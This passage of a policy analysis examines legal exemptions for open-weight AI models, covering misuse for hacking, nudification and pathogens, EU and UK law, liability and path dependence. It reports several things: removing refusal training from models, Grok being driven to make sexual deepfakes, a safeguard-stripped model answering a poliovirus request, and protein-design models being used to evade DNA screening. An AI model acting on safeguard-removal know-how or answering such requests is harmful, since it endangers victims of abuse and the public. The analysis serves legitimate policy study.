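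An important gap in the method is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for instance through a search tool. The models were also far smaller than K3, and larger ones may be better at working out what the filter removed. Filtering may suit biology better than hacking, because a model can do most ordinary work without detailed knowledge of pathogens, whereas the skills needed to attack software overlap with those needed to write it. Moonshot's experience with K3.1 Pro fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since the company may have filtered too little.

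### Defence, research and price

The best-documented defensive use of an open-weight model is Hugging Face's response to the July intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff had to reconstruct the intruding agent's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the data to leading closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. The stolen credentials mentioned in the log also never left the company's systems.

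The case undermines the assumption that defenders will always have better access to the best tools. Here the defenders had worse access than the intruder, whose models were running with reduced safeguards. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises other security teams to plan for the same problem. Hugging Face explicitly declined to treat its experience as an argument against safeguards on closed models, and passed its complaint on to the providers. The providers could remove much of the problem by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them, but that wouldn't help an organisation that isn't allowed to send such data to an outside company. The case is also a single incident, and the victim had unusual expertise and plenty of hardware.

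Open weights also allow independent testing, as in the studies above. CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but to measure what closed models could do, it needed versions that the public can't get. An outside researcher with enough hardware could repeat the GLM-5.2 tests next year on the same model, while a closed developer may by then have changed or withdrawn its own. AISI says that some safety research, including work by its own Model Transparency team, requires access to a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some questions, such as how a bias in the training data affects a model, also require access to that data, which most open-weight developers keep private.

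The evidence on price is mixed. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. In July 2026 AISI found that the open-weight models it compared cost less than the closed ones. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. For DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5, the figures were $0.28 and $12.50. The closed models in AISI's comparison were several months older, and prices per task vary a lot between kinds of work. Open models aren't always cheaper, but some now are by a wide margin, and small security teams and criminals get the same saving.

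The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. They concluded that companies across the American economy were adopting Chinese open-weight models because of their cost, freedom to customise and near-frontier performance. Because the committees are critical of these models, their conclusion is fairly strong evidence that the benefits are real.

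Nobody has reliably estimated the total economic effect of advanced open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues found few studies on the subject and relied on analogies, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. Software and AI models differ too much for that estimate to apply to both. A legislator weighing benefits against harms has good examples of each but no common unit for comparing them.

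### Whether an exemption causes the harm

An exemption causes harm only if the law would otherwise apply to the developer, the duty it waives would have changed what the developer released or how, and that change would have prevented harm that no other available model would have caused anyway. If any of these conditions fails, removing the exemption would not have prevented harm in that case, however harmful the release was.

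The documented harm came from the releases themselves and not from an exemption, because it began before the EU had any duties on model developers. When Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the evidence in February 2024, people had been using open models to make sexual images for about two years. The EU's duties began only in August 2025.

The model reportedly used in the South Korean bank breaches came from a Chinese developer. South Korea's AI law has no open-source exemption, and its threshold of 10^26 operations probably excludes DeepSeek's models, whether or not their weights are public. The American exemption of August 2026 is also irrelevant, since it did not remove any legal duty.

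K3.1 Pro's training probably took more than 10^25 FLOP. If so, EU law has required Moonshot to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, whatever its licence. Moonshot still published the weights, three months after the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. The duties may have influenced how Moonshot prepared the model, but they didn't stop it from releasing a model with these hacking abilities.

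This evidence does not show that exemptions are harmless. The main rules are too new for a useful comparison of releases before and after them, and exemptions from documentation remove some of the records researchers would need to make one. Developers behave very differently without legal duties, which is some evidence that duties could matter. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss to test a maliciously fine-tuned version. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. A legal duty to test would presumably have changed DeepSeek's and Alibaba's behaviour more than OpenAI's. But a test prevents harm only if a bad result leads the developer to filter, delay or withhold the model, and OpenAI's result led it to publish.

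Researchers could get better evidence by comparing open-weight models just above and just below a compute threshold. They could record how long each developer tested its model, what it removed from the training data and whether it withheld anything from release. If developers below the threshold took the same precautions, the exemption would be doing little harm. If they took far fewer, and people then misused their models in ways the precautions would have prevented, critics of the exemption would have the evidence they now lack.

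### Releases from abroad

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and people can still download them when another country tightens the rules for its own developers. Gomes argues that no single country can contain the spread of open weights, and expects restrictions to push some users towards unsupervised services.

His evidence for this displacement comes from related fields. American prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Both examples show that people evade restrictions when they badly want something. Neither measures how misuse would change if a government restricted the release of open-weight models. Some casual misusers might give up.

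A new duty on American open-weight developers would currently do little to reduce the hacking capabilities available to attackers, because the Chinese open-weight model K3.1 Pro is well ahead of the leading American one in general ability. This argument applies only to developers that are behind others. If an American or European company were about to publish the first open model with some dangerous ability, there would be no equivalent Chinese release to justify exempting it.

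The supply of open-weight models from China may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and Chinese developers' licences have become stricter for large commercial users. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, American and European releases could become the most capable models available to download. The marginal risk of those releases would then rise, even if the models were no more dangerous than before, and any exemption covering them would matter more.

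## Who carries the duty to prevent misuse when developers are exempt

An exemption for developers leaves everyone else's duties in place. A person who commits fraud with an open-weight model is still guilty of fraud. Lawmakers have also recently banned AI tools made for sexual abuse. Repositories have to remove some models once they know about them, and companies outside AI, such as DNA manufacturers, can block a later step of an attack. These duties are least effective when the person responsible is anonymous or abroad, or when the harm is too large to repair.

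### Users

Most criminal laws apply regardless of which model the offender used. In the United Kingdom, the Ministry of Justice's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought into force, on 6 February 2026, the offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent or asking someone else to create one. The offence applies whether the offender used a website or an open-weight model on a laptop.

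Finding the offender is harder. Australia, France, Italy and the United States have similar laws, but *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that perpetrators are often difficult to identify and that victims have to do much of the work of reporting. If the offender ran the model privately, police may have only the image and the account that posted it. If the evidence points to someone abroad, police need help from another government, and neither China nor Russia belongs to the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cooperation against computer crime.

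The EU AI Act adds few duties for private users. It now prohibits deployers from using AI to make sexual images of people without their consent, but its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so they are subject only to national criminal law. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but only if the offender makes them public.

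### The EU's ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. Openly licensed systems are not exempt. Under the Act's new text, a provider breaks the ban by supplying a system intended to make such images. A provider also breaks it if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome "without requiring significant technical modification".

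The ban clearly covers undressing apps, because they are intended for this use. It can also cover a general image model if its safeguards are poor, so it gives open-weight developers a duty that the open-source exemption doesn't remove. The preamble's examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training and filters. Data cleaning holds up best once the weights are public, so a developer that plans to publish them has a strong reason to do it. If people later get around the safeguards, the provider only has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system.

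The ban less clearly covers weights on their own, because it applies to AI systems and a file of weights is only a model. The Act also defines placing on the market as supplying a product in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A company that posts a model to attract customers meets that definition, but a hobbyist who posts an undressing model may not. A regulator could still argue that the hobbyist had put the system into service, which the Act also prohibits.

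While legislators were drafting the ban, it was controversial whether the original developer should be responsible for misuse. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued that whoever removes a model's safeguards should be liable, not the provider of the underlying model. They pointed out that no provider can guarantee that nobody will bypass its safeguards. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reads the final rules as accepting this argument by treating a deliberately modified open model as a new system for which the modifier is liable.

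The text supports that reading only if the change is "significant", a word it doesn't define. Removing refusal training takes very little compute but can change a model's behaviour completely. If authorities judge significance by effort, the original developer has to anticipate the change, but if they judge it by effect, responsibility passes to the modifier, who may be impossible to find. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025 and don't cover the new bans.

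### The British tool offences

British law avoids some of these uncertainties. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a "thing" for use in creating fake intimate images. A thing can be a program, a service or electronic information, including a file of model weights. The supplier needn't be acting commercially. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the accused had made or supplied it for that use. The accused have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

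Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates offences, with a maximum sentence of five years, for tools made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, including possessing them. Police who found such a model on a suspect's laptop wouldn't need to find any images, which partly makes up for having no hosting company to monitor what people do at home. The official text still marks the section as prospective, meaning it isn't yet in force.

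The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says offenders take ordinary models, train them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds and removes such material, found an anonymous web page with links to models of 128 named victims. IWF (2026) also found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" whose models other people misuse.

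| Rule | Published general model | Variant fine-tuned for abuse | App or website |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Covered if it counts as a system, such images are foreseeable and easy to reproduce, and safeguards are inadequate | Covered, with doubt about non-commercial releases | Covered |
| UK offence, fake intimate images | Normally not covered | Covered | Covered |
| UK offence, child abuse images (not yet in force) | Not covered | Covered, including possession | Covered |

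These rules apply only to sexual images, so they don't prohibit publishing a text model whose refusal training someone has removed. Computer-crime law comes closest to doing so. The UK's Computer Misuse Act, for example, makes it an offence to supply a program believing that someone will probably use it for hacking. But under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a program has widespread legitimate uses, as most general models do.

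### The first days of the EU ban

Nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still available in Germany and Italy on the morning the EU ban took effect, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Ten sites were tested with an AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight started to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result without payment. This strongly suggests that the sites lack safeguards but doesn't quite prove a breach, because the ban protects only identifiable people. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process images, or a legal way to test them with photographs donated by real people.

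At least two of the sites send photos to a model they label as Qwen, the name of Alibaba's open-weight models. If the labels are accurate, these tools run on open weights, but it isn't known whether the operators altered the model first. But this kind of abuse doesn't require open weights. The case that drew the most public attention in 2026 involved Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Köver says users got it to make countless sexual deepfakes, including of children.

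A single day is too short to judge a ban. Penalties can reach 35 million euros or 7% of global turnover, but they have little effect on an operator that nobody can find. Shultz and colleagues found that many operators are anonymous or outside the EU. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), the only one of the ten sites that seemed to have been taken down was governed by Estonian law. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and Austria's Green party, Grüne (2026), complained that the country still hadn't named its authority.

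The Commission has meanwhile turned to companies that are easy to find, sending Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of nudification tools. Such companies have influence because nudification sites rely on mainstream firms such as Cloudflare and Google to operate. Shultz and colleagues would go further, giving app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars a legal duty to check whom they serve.

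### Repositories and cloud companies

A repository is usually liable only for what it knows about. Under both British offences, a host is not liable if it stored an illegal tool unknowingly and removed it promptly after finding out. The EU's Digital Services Act also relies on notices from users and sets no fixed deadline for removal. The United States and the UK now require platforms to remove fake intimate images within 48 hours, according to Shultz and colleagues, but those deadlines don't cover the models that produced the images.

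A host that has to act only once it knows about an illegal model has little legal reason to look for one. Finding one would also be difficult, because the host can't tell a model's purpose from its weights file, and an uploader can describe an undressing model as a tool for fashion design.

Repositories sometimes remove models without a legal order. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from a forum known for racism. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media reported that July that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. One repository's ban therefore does little if another accepts the same files. Hugging Face also hosts thousands of models whose safeguards have been removed. These are mostly legal, so a duty to remove illegal tools wouldn't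 affect most of them.

Cloud companies could check customers' identities, as banks do. The US proposal of January 2024 would have required this for foreign customers, including anyone who rented a server only to run a downloaded model. Ansari reviews proposals for cloud companies to keep records and enforce rules, and explains why this is harder when customers run models than when they train them. Large training runs take a long time and involve a few identifiable customers. Requests to a running model are small, numerous and often automated, and monitoring them intrudes on users' privacy.

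An identity check alone would still give police someone to question afterwards, at least for models too large to run at home.

### DNA orders and software flaws

Someone who gets instructions from an AI model for making a pathogen usually still needs genetic material. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Members of an industry consortium have done so voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the US government adopted a policy that federally funded researchers should buy only from suppliers that screen their orders, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered that the policy be revised. The UK has voluntary guidance, and the European Commission proposed compulsory rules in December 2025.

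Screening has serious gaps. In an FBI-approved test, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that openly available protein-design models could be used to rewrite known toxins so that screening software missed many of the altered versions. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. Screening can therefore remain useful as open models improve, but only if suppliers keep updating it and buyers can't switch to a supplier that doesn't screen.

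For hacking, the equivalent is to remove the flaws that attackers exploit. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting and, from December 2027, to design their products securely and provide security updates. Fixing flaws protects against human hackers and against attacks that use open or closed models. But an update helps only the organisations that install it, and many hospitals and factories run old equipment that they can't easily replace.

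These measures don't depend on knowing who the attacker is or which model they used, but they exist only for harms that need a further ingredient from a supplier. Making a fake nude takes only a photograph and a computer, so there is no order for a supplier to screen.

### One altered model, from developer to victim

Suppose a small French company publishes an image model trained with well under 10^25 FLOP, under a licence that qualifies for the EU exemption. The company has removed sexual images from the training data. Someone using a false name fine-tunes the model to undress people in photographs and uploads the result to an American repository. A man in a third country downloads it, makes fake nudes of a woman in Ireland and posts them on a social network.

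| Who | What the law requires | Can authorities find them? | Where enforcement fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| French developer | Adequate safeguards under the EU ban | Yes | The company may have complied, and need not have documented its tests |
| Anonymous modifier | Not to supply an undressing tool in the EU | Only with useful account data | False name, and perhaps no commercial activity |
| Repository | To act on a notice about illegal content | Yes | Other copies remain |
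| User abroad | To obey his own country's criminal law, and possibly Ireland's | Perhaps, through the account that posted the images | His country may not cooperate |
| Social network | To remove the images | Yes | People may already have seen or saved them |

The woman can probably get the images removed from the social network. But perhaps nobody will ever be punished for making them, because the two people who clearly did wrong are the hardest to find and the companies that are easy to find may have obeyed the law.

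Ending the exemption would do little for her. The French company would have to write technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on its model, but neither would identify who modified the model or who used it. The documentation might show whether the company had tested how easily someone could adapt the model for this purpose, which could matter if she sued.

### Civil liability for altered models

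A victim who can't find the wrongdoer may look for a company to sue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require victims to prove negligence. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that publishes a model to promote a paid service would probably not qualify. But anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as the manufacturer of the new version, so in the French example the anonymous modifier would be liable for the modified model.

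American law varies by state, but two New York cases resemble this problem. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a moulding machine after his employer cut a hole in its safety gate. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the altered design, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) concerned a meat grinder without its guard. The same court held that a manufacturer might still have to warn people about the danger of removing a safety device.

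If courts treated refusal training like the safety gate, a developer wouldn't be liable under the New York rule for what a model does after someone removes that training, though the developer might have to warn about the risk. The analogy is flawed because a warning can help a factory worker but does nothing for the victim of someone who removed the safeguard on purpose. Courts in some other states hold manufacturers responsible for alterations they could foresee, and the removal of refusal training is easy to foresee. Developers in those states would have more reason to test a model without its safeguards before publishing it.

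Strict liability for every alteration might lead a university to stop publishing models, whereas large companies could insure themselves or pay damages. A negligence rule would reduce this problem, because a developer that had tested its model and taken sensible precautions would usually not be liable. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann want protection for open-source providers that take reasonable precautions.

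### Responsibility, control and very large harms

In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues that the law should give each party duties over the decisions it makes. Developers control training, testing and release. Repositories control what they display about a model's origin and how they check files. Companies that build products decide which data and tools a model can use and when a human must approve its actions. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this with road safety, where carmakers certify vehicles, drivers need licences, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

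By this principle, developers shouldn't have to monitor copies they can't see, but they should have to test their models before release.

Spreading duties in this way works best when harms are frequent enough for courts and lawmakers to learn from them and small enough for someone to pay for them. A release might create a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster costing $100 billion, which is an expected damage of $100 million a year. A developer worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so even if courts always held it liable, its expected loss would be only $1 million a year. A precaution that cost $10 million a year and halved the risk would reduce society's expected damage by $50 million a year but the developer's expected loss by only $500,000. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance could reduce it, but an insurer can also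 run out of money.

Criminal law has a similar limit. Prison may deter a fraudster but probably not someone who plans to die in an attack, and punishing the attacker can't reverse a pandemic. For harms like these, the useful duties are those that apply before an attack, to the developer, the DNA supplier or anyone else who could stop it.

Buytaert accepts part of this. If a model made catastrophic harm much easier, he writes, its release could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. He would let a government block a release given clear evidence that the model would make such harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, but he thought one would eventually appear. But without a duty to test, a government might not get the evidence before the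 weights were public.

### Which rules need the developer's records

An exemption does not change the rules on fraud, hacking and intimate images, the British tool offences, hosts' removal duties, DNA screening or product-security law, because none of them relies on a duty that the exemption lifts. Private use makes them harder to enforce, but police would have the same difficulty even if the developer had written every document the AI Act can require.

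Exempting developers weakens the rules for companies that build on open models. These companies keep the same duties, but an exempt developer doesn't have to give them the usual information about the model's abilities and limits. The AI Act partly compensates by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. Openly licensed components are exempt from this requirement, but general-purpose models are not. The requirement looks difficult to apply to a developer that posts model files for anyone to download and never learns who used them.

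The missing records matter most for rules that judge what a developer did before release. To show that an image model lacked adequate safeguards, or that a model below the compute threshold should be classified as posing systemic risk, European authorities need to know what the developer tested and found. An exempt developer may have no such record. Authorities can test the published weights to see what the model does, but not to learn what the developer knew. Product liability law has the same weakness. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses, but the company may have no test records to disclose.

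The burden of proof strongly affects a developer's incentive to keep records. Under the British offence on fake intimate images, the accused must prove that they took all reasonable steps, so a developer at risk of prosecution would want good records even if no other law required them. Where a regulator or victim must prove that the precautions were inadequate, missing records help the developer.

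## The argument that early exemptions are hard to revisit

Critics of open-source exemptions worry that legislators who grant one early won't be able to withdraw it, even if open-weight models turn out to be dangerous. By then, companies will rely on the exemption and lobby to keep it, and nobody will be able to recall the published weights. Supporters of open models worry instead that early restrictions will outlast the fears that led to them. Both arguments rest on path dependence, the tendency of an early choice to make it harder to choose differently later.

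### Path dependence

Economists developed the idea to explain why some technologies survive after losing their original advantage. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the standard keyboard to an early typewriter whose inventor rearranged the letters to stop the typebars jamming. In 1880 there were only about 5,000 of these machines in the United States, and other designs soon avoided the jams. But typists had begun to learn touch typing on QWERTY, so employers bought QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so by the mid-1890s the industry had settled on QWERTY.

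David identified three causes: machines and skills had to match, the system became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, and people couldn't recover what they had invested in learning it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed with a mathematical model that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that isn't the most efficient, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it.

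Scholars disagree about whether QWERTY was a mistake. Kay argues in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* that it was a highly efficient answer to the problems of its time. An exemption could likewise be very hard to remove and still be good policy.

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applies path dependence to laws and institutions. He defines it narrowly, as a process in which each step along a path makes leaving it harder. An urn holding one red ball and one black one illustrates this. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The final mix could be almost anything, but the first few draws largely determine it.

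According to Pierson, politics is often harder to change than the market. A company with a bad product loses customers to competitors, but a bad law faces no such pressure. Voters can rarely tell which law caused a problem. A politician who repeals a law faces the drawbacks at once, while the benefits may arrive under a successor. Legislators also make some rules hard to change on purpose, to bind opponents who may win the next election. The one-way thresholds in the July FRONTIER Act were rules of this kind.

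The economists Liebowitz and Margolis had objected that avoidable lock-in should be rare, because investors who recognise a better option can profit by backing it. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better law or sell shares in it. He accepts that governments can sometimes move everyone to a new path at once, as Britain did when it adopted the metric system, but thinks this works mainly where switching itself is easy and the difficulty is getting everyone to do it together.

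### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a related problem. Early in a technology's life, people know too little about its harms to control it well. Later they know enough, but groups with an interest in the technology have formed and obstruct control. This is as much a reason to distrust early rules as to regulate early, because legislators who can't foresee the harm may restrict the wrong thing.

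Regulators have done better since Collingridge wrote than his dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that regulators in industrial democracies often start late and then catch up. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Nuclear power and aviation became safe partly because a limited number of expert organisations run them, which made it possible to build precautions into equipment, training and routine.

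Open-weight models are harder to regulate late than cars. A file of weights doesn't eventually wear out as a dirty car does, and anyone may be running it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* warns that late regulation counts as a success only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

### How an exemption could become permanent

No published work seems to apply Pierson or Collingridge by name to open-source exemptions. The closest is a warning from LawAI, a legal research institute, about California's rules for frontier models. LawAI expects any fixed criterion to cover models that prove harmless, miss ones that deserve attention, or both. It also predicts that legislators will leave out any means of updating the rule unless determined advocates push for one. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that even a regulator with the power to update such criteria may find it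 difficult.

The argument starts with the businesses that build on exempt models. The investment firm a16z, which has a stake in the matter, says in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that investors are putting billions of dollars into companies with an open approach. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) counted more than 38,000 models derived from Mistral's, 140,000 from Meta's Llama and 160,000 from Alibaba's Qwen.

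These numbers are evidence that many people depend on open-weight models, but not that they depend on an exemption. Llama's licence requires the largest companies to get separate permission, so Llama probably doesn't qualify for the EU exemption. If the EU repealed the exemption, most people who fine-tune models would have no new duties, because the duties it lifts fall on the original developer. They would suffer only if developers stopped publishing models, and duties this cheap to meet are unlikely to stop a large company. By Pierson's reasoning, an exemption this narrow should be fairly easy to reverse. An exemption from licensing or liability would be worth much more to its beneficiaries and harder to take away.

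Beneficiaries also organise, and political groups are hard to start but tend to last. Pierson cites a study of 40 mass-membership American associations founded before 1900, ten of which still enrolled more than 1% of the population a century or more later. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) lists legal and regulatory advantages among companies' strategic reasons for releasing models openly, and considers much of the talk about innovation and democratisation an unproven basis for special treatment. Atkinson used to be a lawyer at Ai2, which publishes open models. The industry coalition of July 2026 already exists and could defend an exemption as readily as it opposed restrictions. The people a future model will harm don't yet know that it will harm them, so they can't form a group.

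However, that coalition formed to resist new restrictions, so open models would have powerful defenders even without an exemption. Their opponents can organise too, as authors and publishers did to secure the EU's requirement for a training-data summary.

Agencies and courts may come to treat an exemption as settled. In May 2025, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* called the EU AI Act's definition of open source ambiguous. Two months later, the European Commission's guidelines supplied a clearer one. Developers can now write licences to fit that definition, and the Commission would have to justify changing it. Officials may also be slow to see a reason for change. Pierson reviews psychological research in which people dealing with complex matters absorb evidence that fits what they already believe and filter out the rest.

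So far there is little evidence that early exemptions have become hard to revisit. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice. Legislators reopened the Act in 2026 and left the exemption alone, but that reform aimed at simplification, and it doesn't show that anyone tried and failed to repeal the exemption. The American testing exemption of August 2026 is even less settled, because it rests on an unpublished framework that the White House can change without Congress.

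If other countries copy a definition, it becomes harder for any one of them to change it. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of railways, which nearly always adopted the gauge of connecting lines even when their engineers preferred another. New York and Illinois have similarly adopted California's revenue test, and a state that now wanted a different test would have to give up that uniformity. The EU's open-source clause has not spread in this way, since neither South Korea's law nor the Chinese scholars' proposal copies it.

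The obstacles described so far are legal, and a legislature with enough votes can remove them, but repealing an exemption doesn't remove copies of weights that have already been published. Some members of an online forum for people who run models at home see this as a strategy. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the forum, quotes the view that companies that release weights are "preemptively making any legislation against AI a lot harder". This is evidence of what enthusiasts think and only weak evidence of companies' motives, but releasing weights does make later legislation harder. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes a researcher who told a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed that he wanted to start a pandemic, and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, and whether or not its answer would have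 worked, a future law would not stop existing copies from answering the same question.

Repealing an exemption would still restrict future models, but that helps mainly against attackers who need the newest capabilities. Permanent copies of released models can also make legislators less willing to repeal it, since they may see no point in restricting what everyone already has. But only the copies that developers wouldn't have published otherwise can be attributed to the exemption.

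### How a restriction could become permanent

Restrictions can become entrenched in much the same way. AI Frontiers argues that licensing, export controls and vague liability rules are easier to comply with for companies that keep control of their models. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* raises concerns about gaps in the rules for open models, but agrees that broad liability and monitoring duties implicitly favour closed ones. Closed developers would therefore gain customers from such rules and have a reason to defend them. After some years, hospitals and public agencies would have built their work around a few paid services, so they would also find it disruptive to change the rules.

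Agencies and professions form around restrictions as well, such as the auditors that Illinois will require and the verifiers that several bills in Congress would create. Auditors who earn their income from compulsory audits are unlikely to campaign to abolish them. An official who lifts a restriction may be blamed for the next accident, while few people will blame an official who keeps it for the useful models that are never released. The precautions built into aviation made it safe, but they also show that such routines last, and they would last just as long if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

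The people who lose most from a restriction may be unable to complain. A company that has built a product on an open model has staff, customers and perhaps a trade association to speak for it. Suppose instead that a liability rule stops a university from publishing a model that someone would have adapted for a language commercial developers ignore. The speakers of that language never see the product, and the person who would have made it does something else. When legislators review the rule, they will hear from companies that pay to comply with it, but they will have no figure like the 160,000 derivative models to show what the rule prevented.

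Lifting the restriction may not undo its effects. Teams will have dispersed, and some users will have moved to unsupervised or foreign services with no reason to return. Gomes thinks subsidised access to monitored cloud services could keep more users where auditors can see what happens.

Published weights can't be recalled, as AI Frontiers also acknowledges, but a developer that keeps a restricted model on its own servers can publish it the day after the restriction ends. Much of the harm from a needless restriction is therefore delay, though years of delay can do serious damage.

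Recent experience only weakly supports the mirror argument, that early restrictions are hard to reverse. The Biden administration's export control on closed model weights lasted four months before the Trump administration abandoned it, and the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems. These reversals suggest that AI restrictions aren't especially durable when large companies or governments object to them. But both happened before companies had to comply, so auditors, habits and protected businesses had no time to develop. The claim that nobody lobbies for lost projects is also less convincing given that about 270 organisations signed a letter for open weights, though it is more plausible for small and unusual projects than for Nvidia's customers.

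The two camps disagree less about policy than their arguments suggest. If necessary, AI Frontiers would accept mandatory outside evaluation of frontier models before release, as long as models remained open by default. Atkinson would abolish general exemptions but keep a narrow one for genuine non-commercial research.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a legislature can exempt open-weight models now or restrict them first, and that there are two periods. Exempting yields a benefit of 1 in the first period. There is then a 20% chance that the exemption proves harmful, with a loss of 10, or 5 if the legislature repeals it in time. If it proves harmless, it yields another 1 in the second period. Let r be the chance that the legislature manages a timely repeal when one is needed. Then:

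value of exempting = 1 + 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × (10 − 5r) = r − 0.2

Restricting first yields nothing in the first period. The legislature then learns whether open-weight models are harmful. If they aren't, it lifts the restriction with probability q and gets 1 in the second period:

value of restricting first = 0.8q

| Chance of a needed repeal (r) | Chance of lifting a needless restriction (q) | Exempt first | Restrict first |
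|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 90% | −0.10 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.10 | 0.08 |

Exempting first is better only if r, the chance that the exemption is repealed, is greater than 0.2 + 0.8q, where q is the chance that restrictions are lifted. If r is below 20%, exempting first is worse however unlikely restrictions are to be lifted. Above 20%, the choice requires estimates of both chances. With a 60% chance of repeal, for example, exempting first is better if restrictions have a 10% chance of being lifted, but worse if they have a 90% chance.

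The loss of 5 that remains after a timely repeal comes from copies already in circulation. If repeal could recall them and remove the whole loss, an exemption with a 90% chance of repeal would be worth 1.6 instead of 0.7. That gain of 0.9 is slightly more than the 0.8 gained by raising the chance of repeal from 10% to 90%. With these numbers, the permanence of the copies matters about as much as the difficulty of repealing the exemption.

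If the chance of harm is 10% instead of 20%, exempting first is at least as good at every value of r and q. If it is 40%, restricting first is always better. How hard a policy is to reverse affects the choice only between those extremes, so both arguments about permanence matter little to someone who is confident that open-weight models are safe or that they are dangerous.

### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

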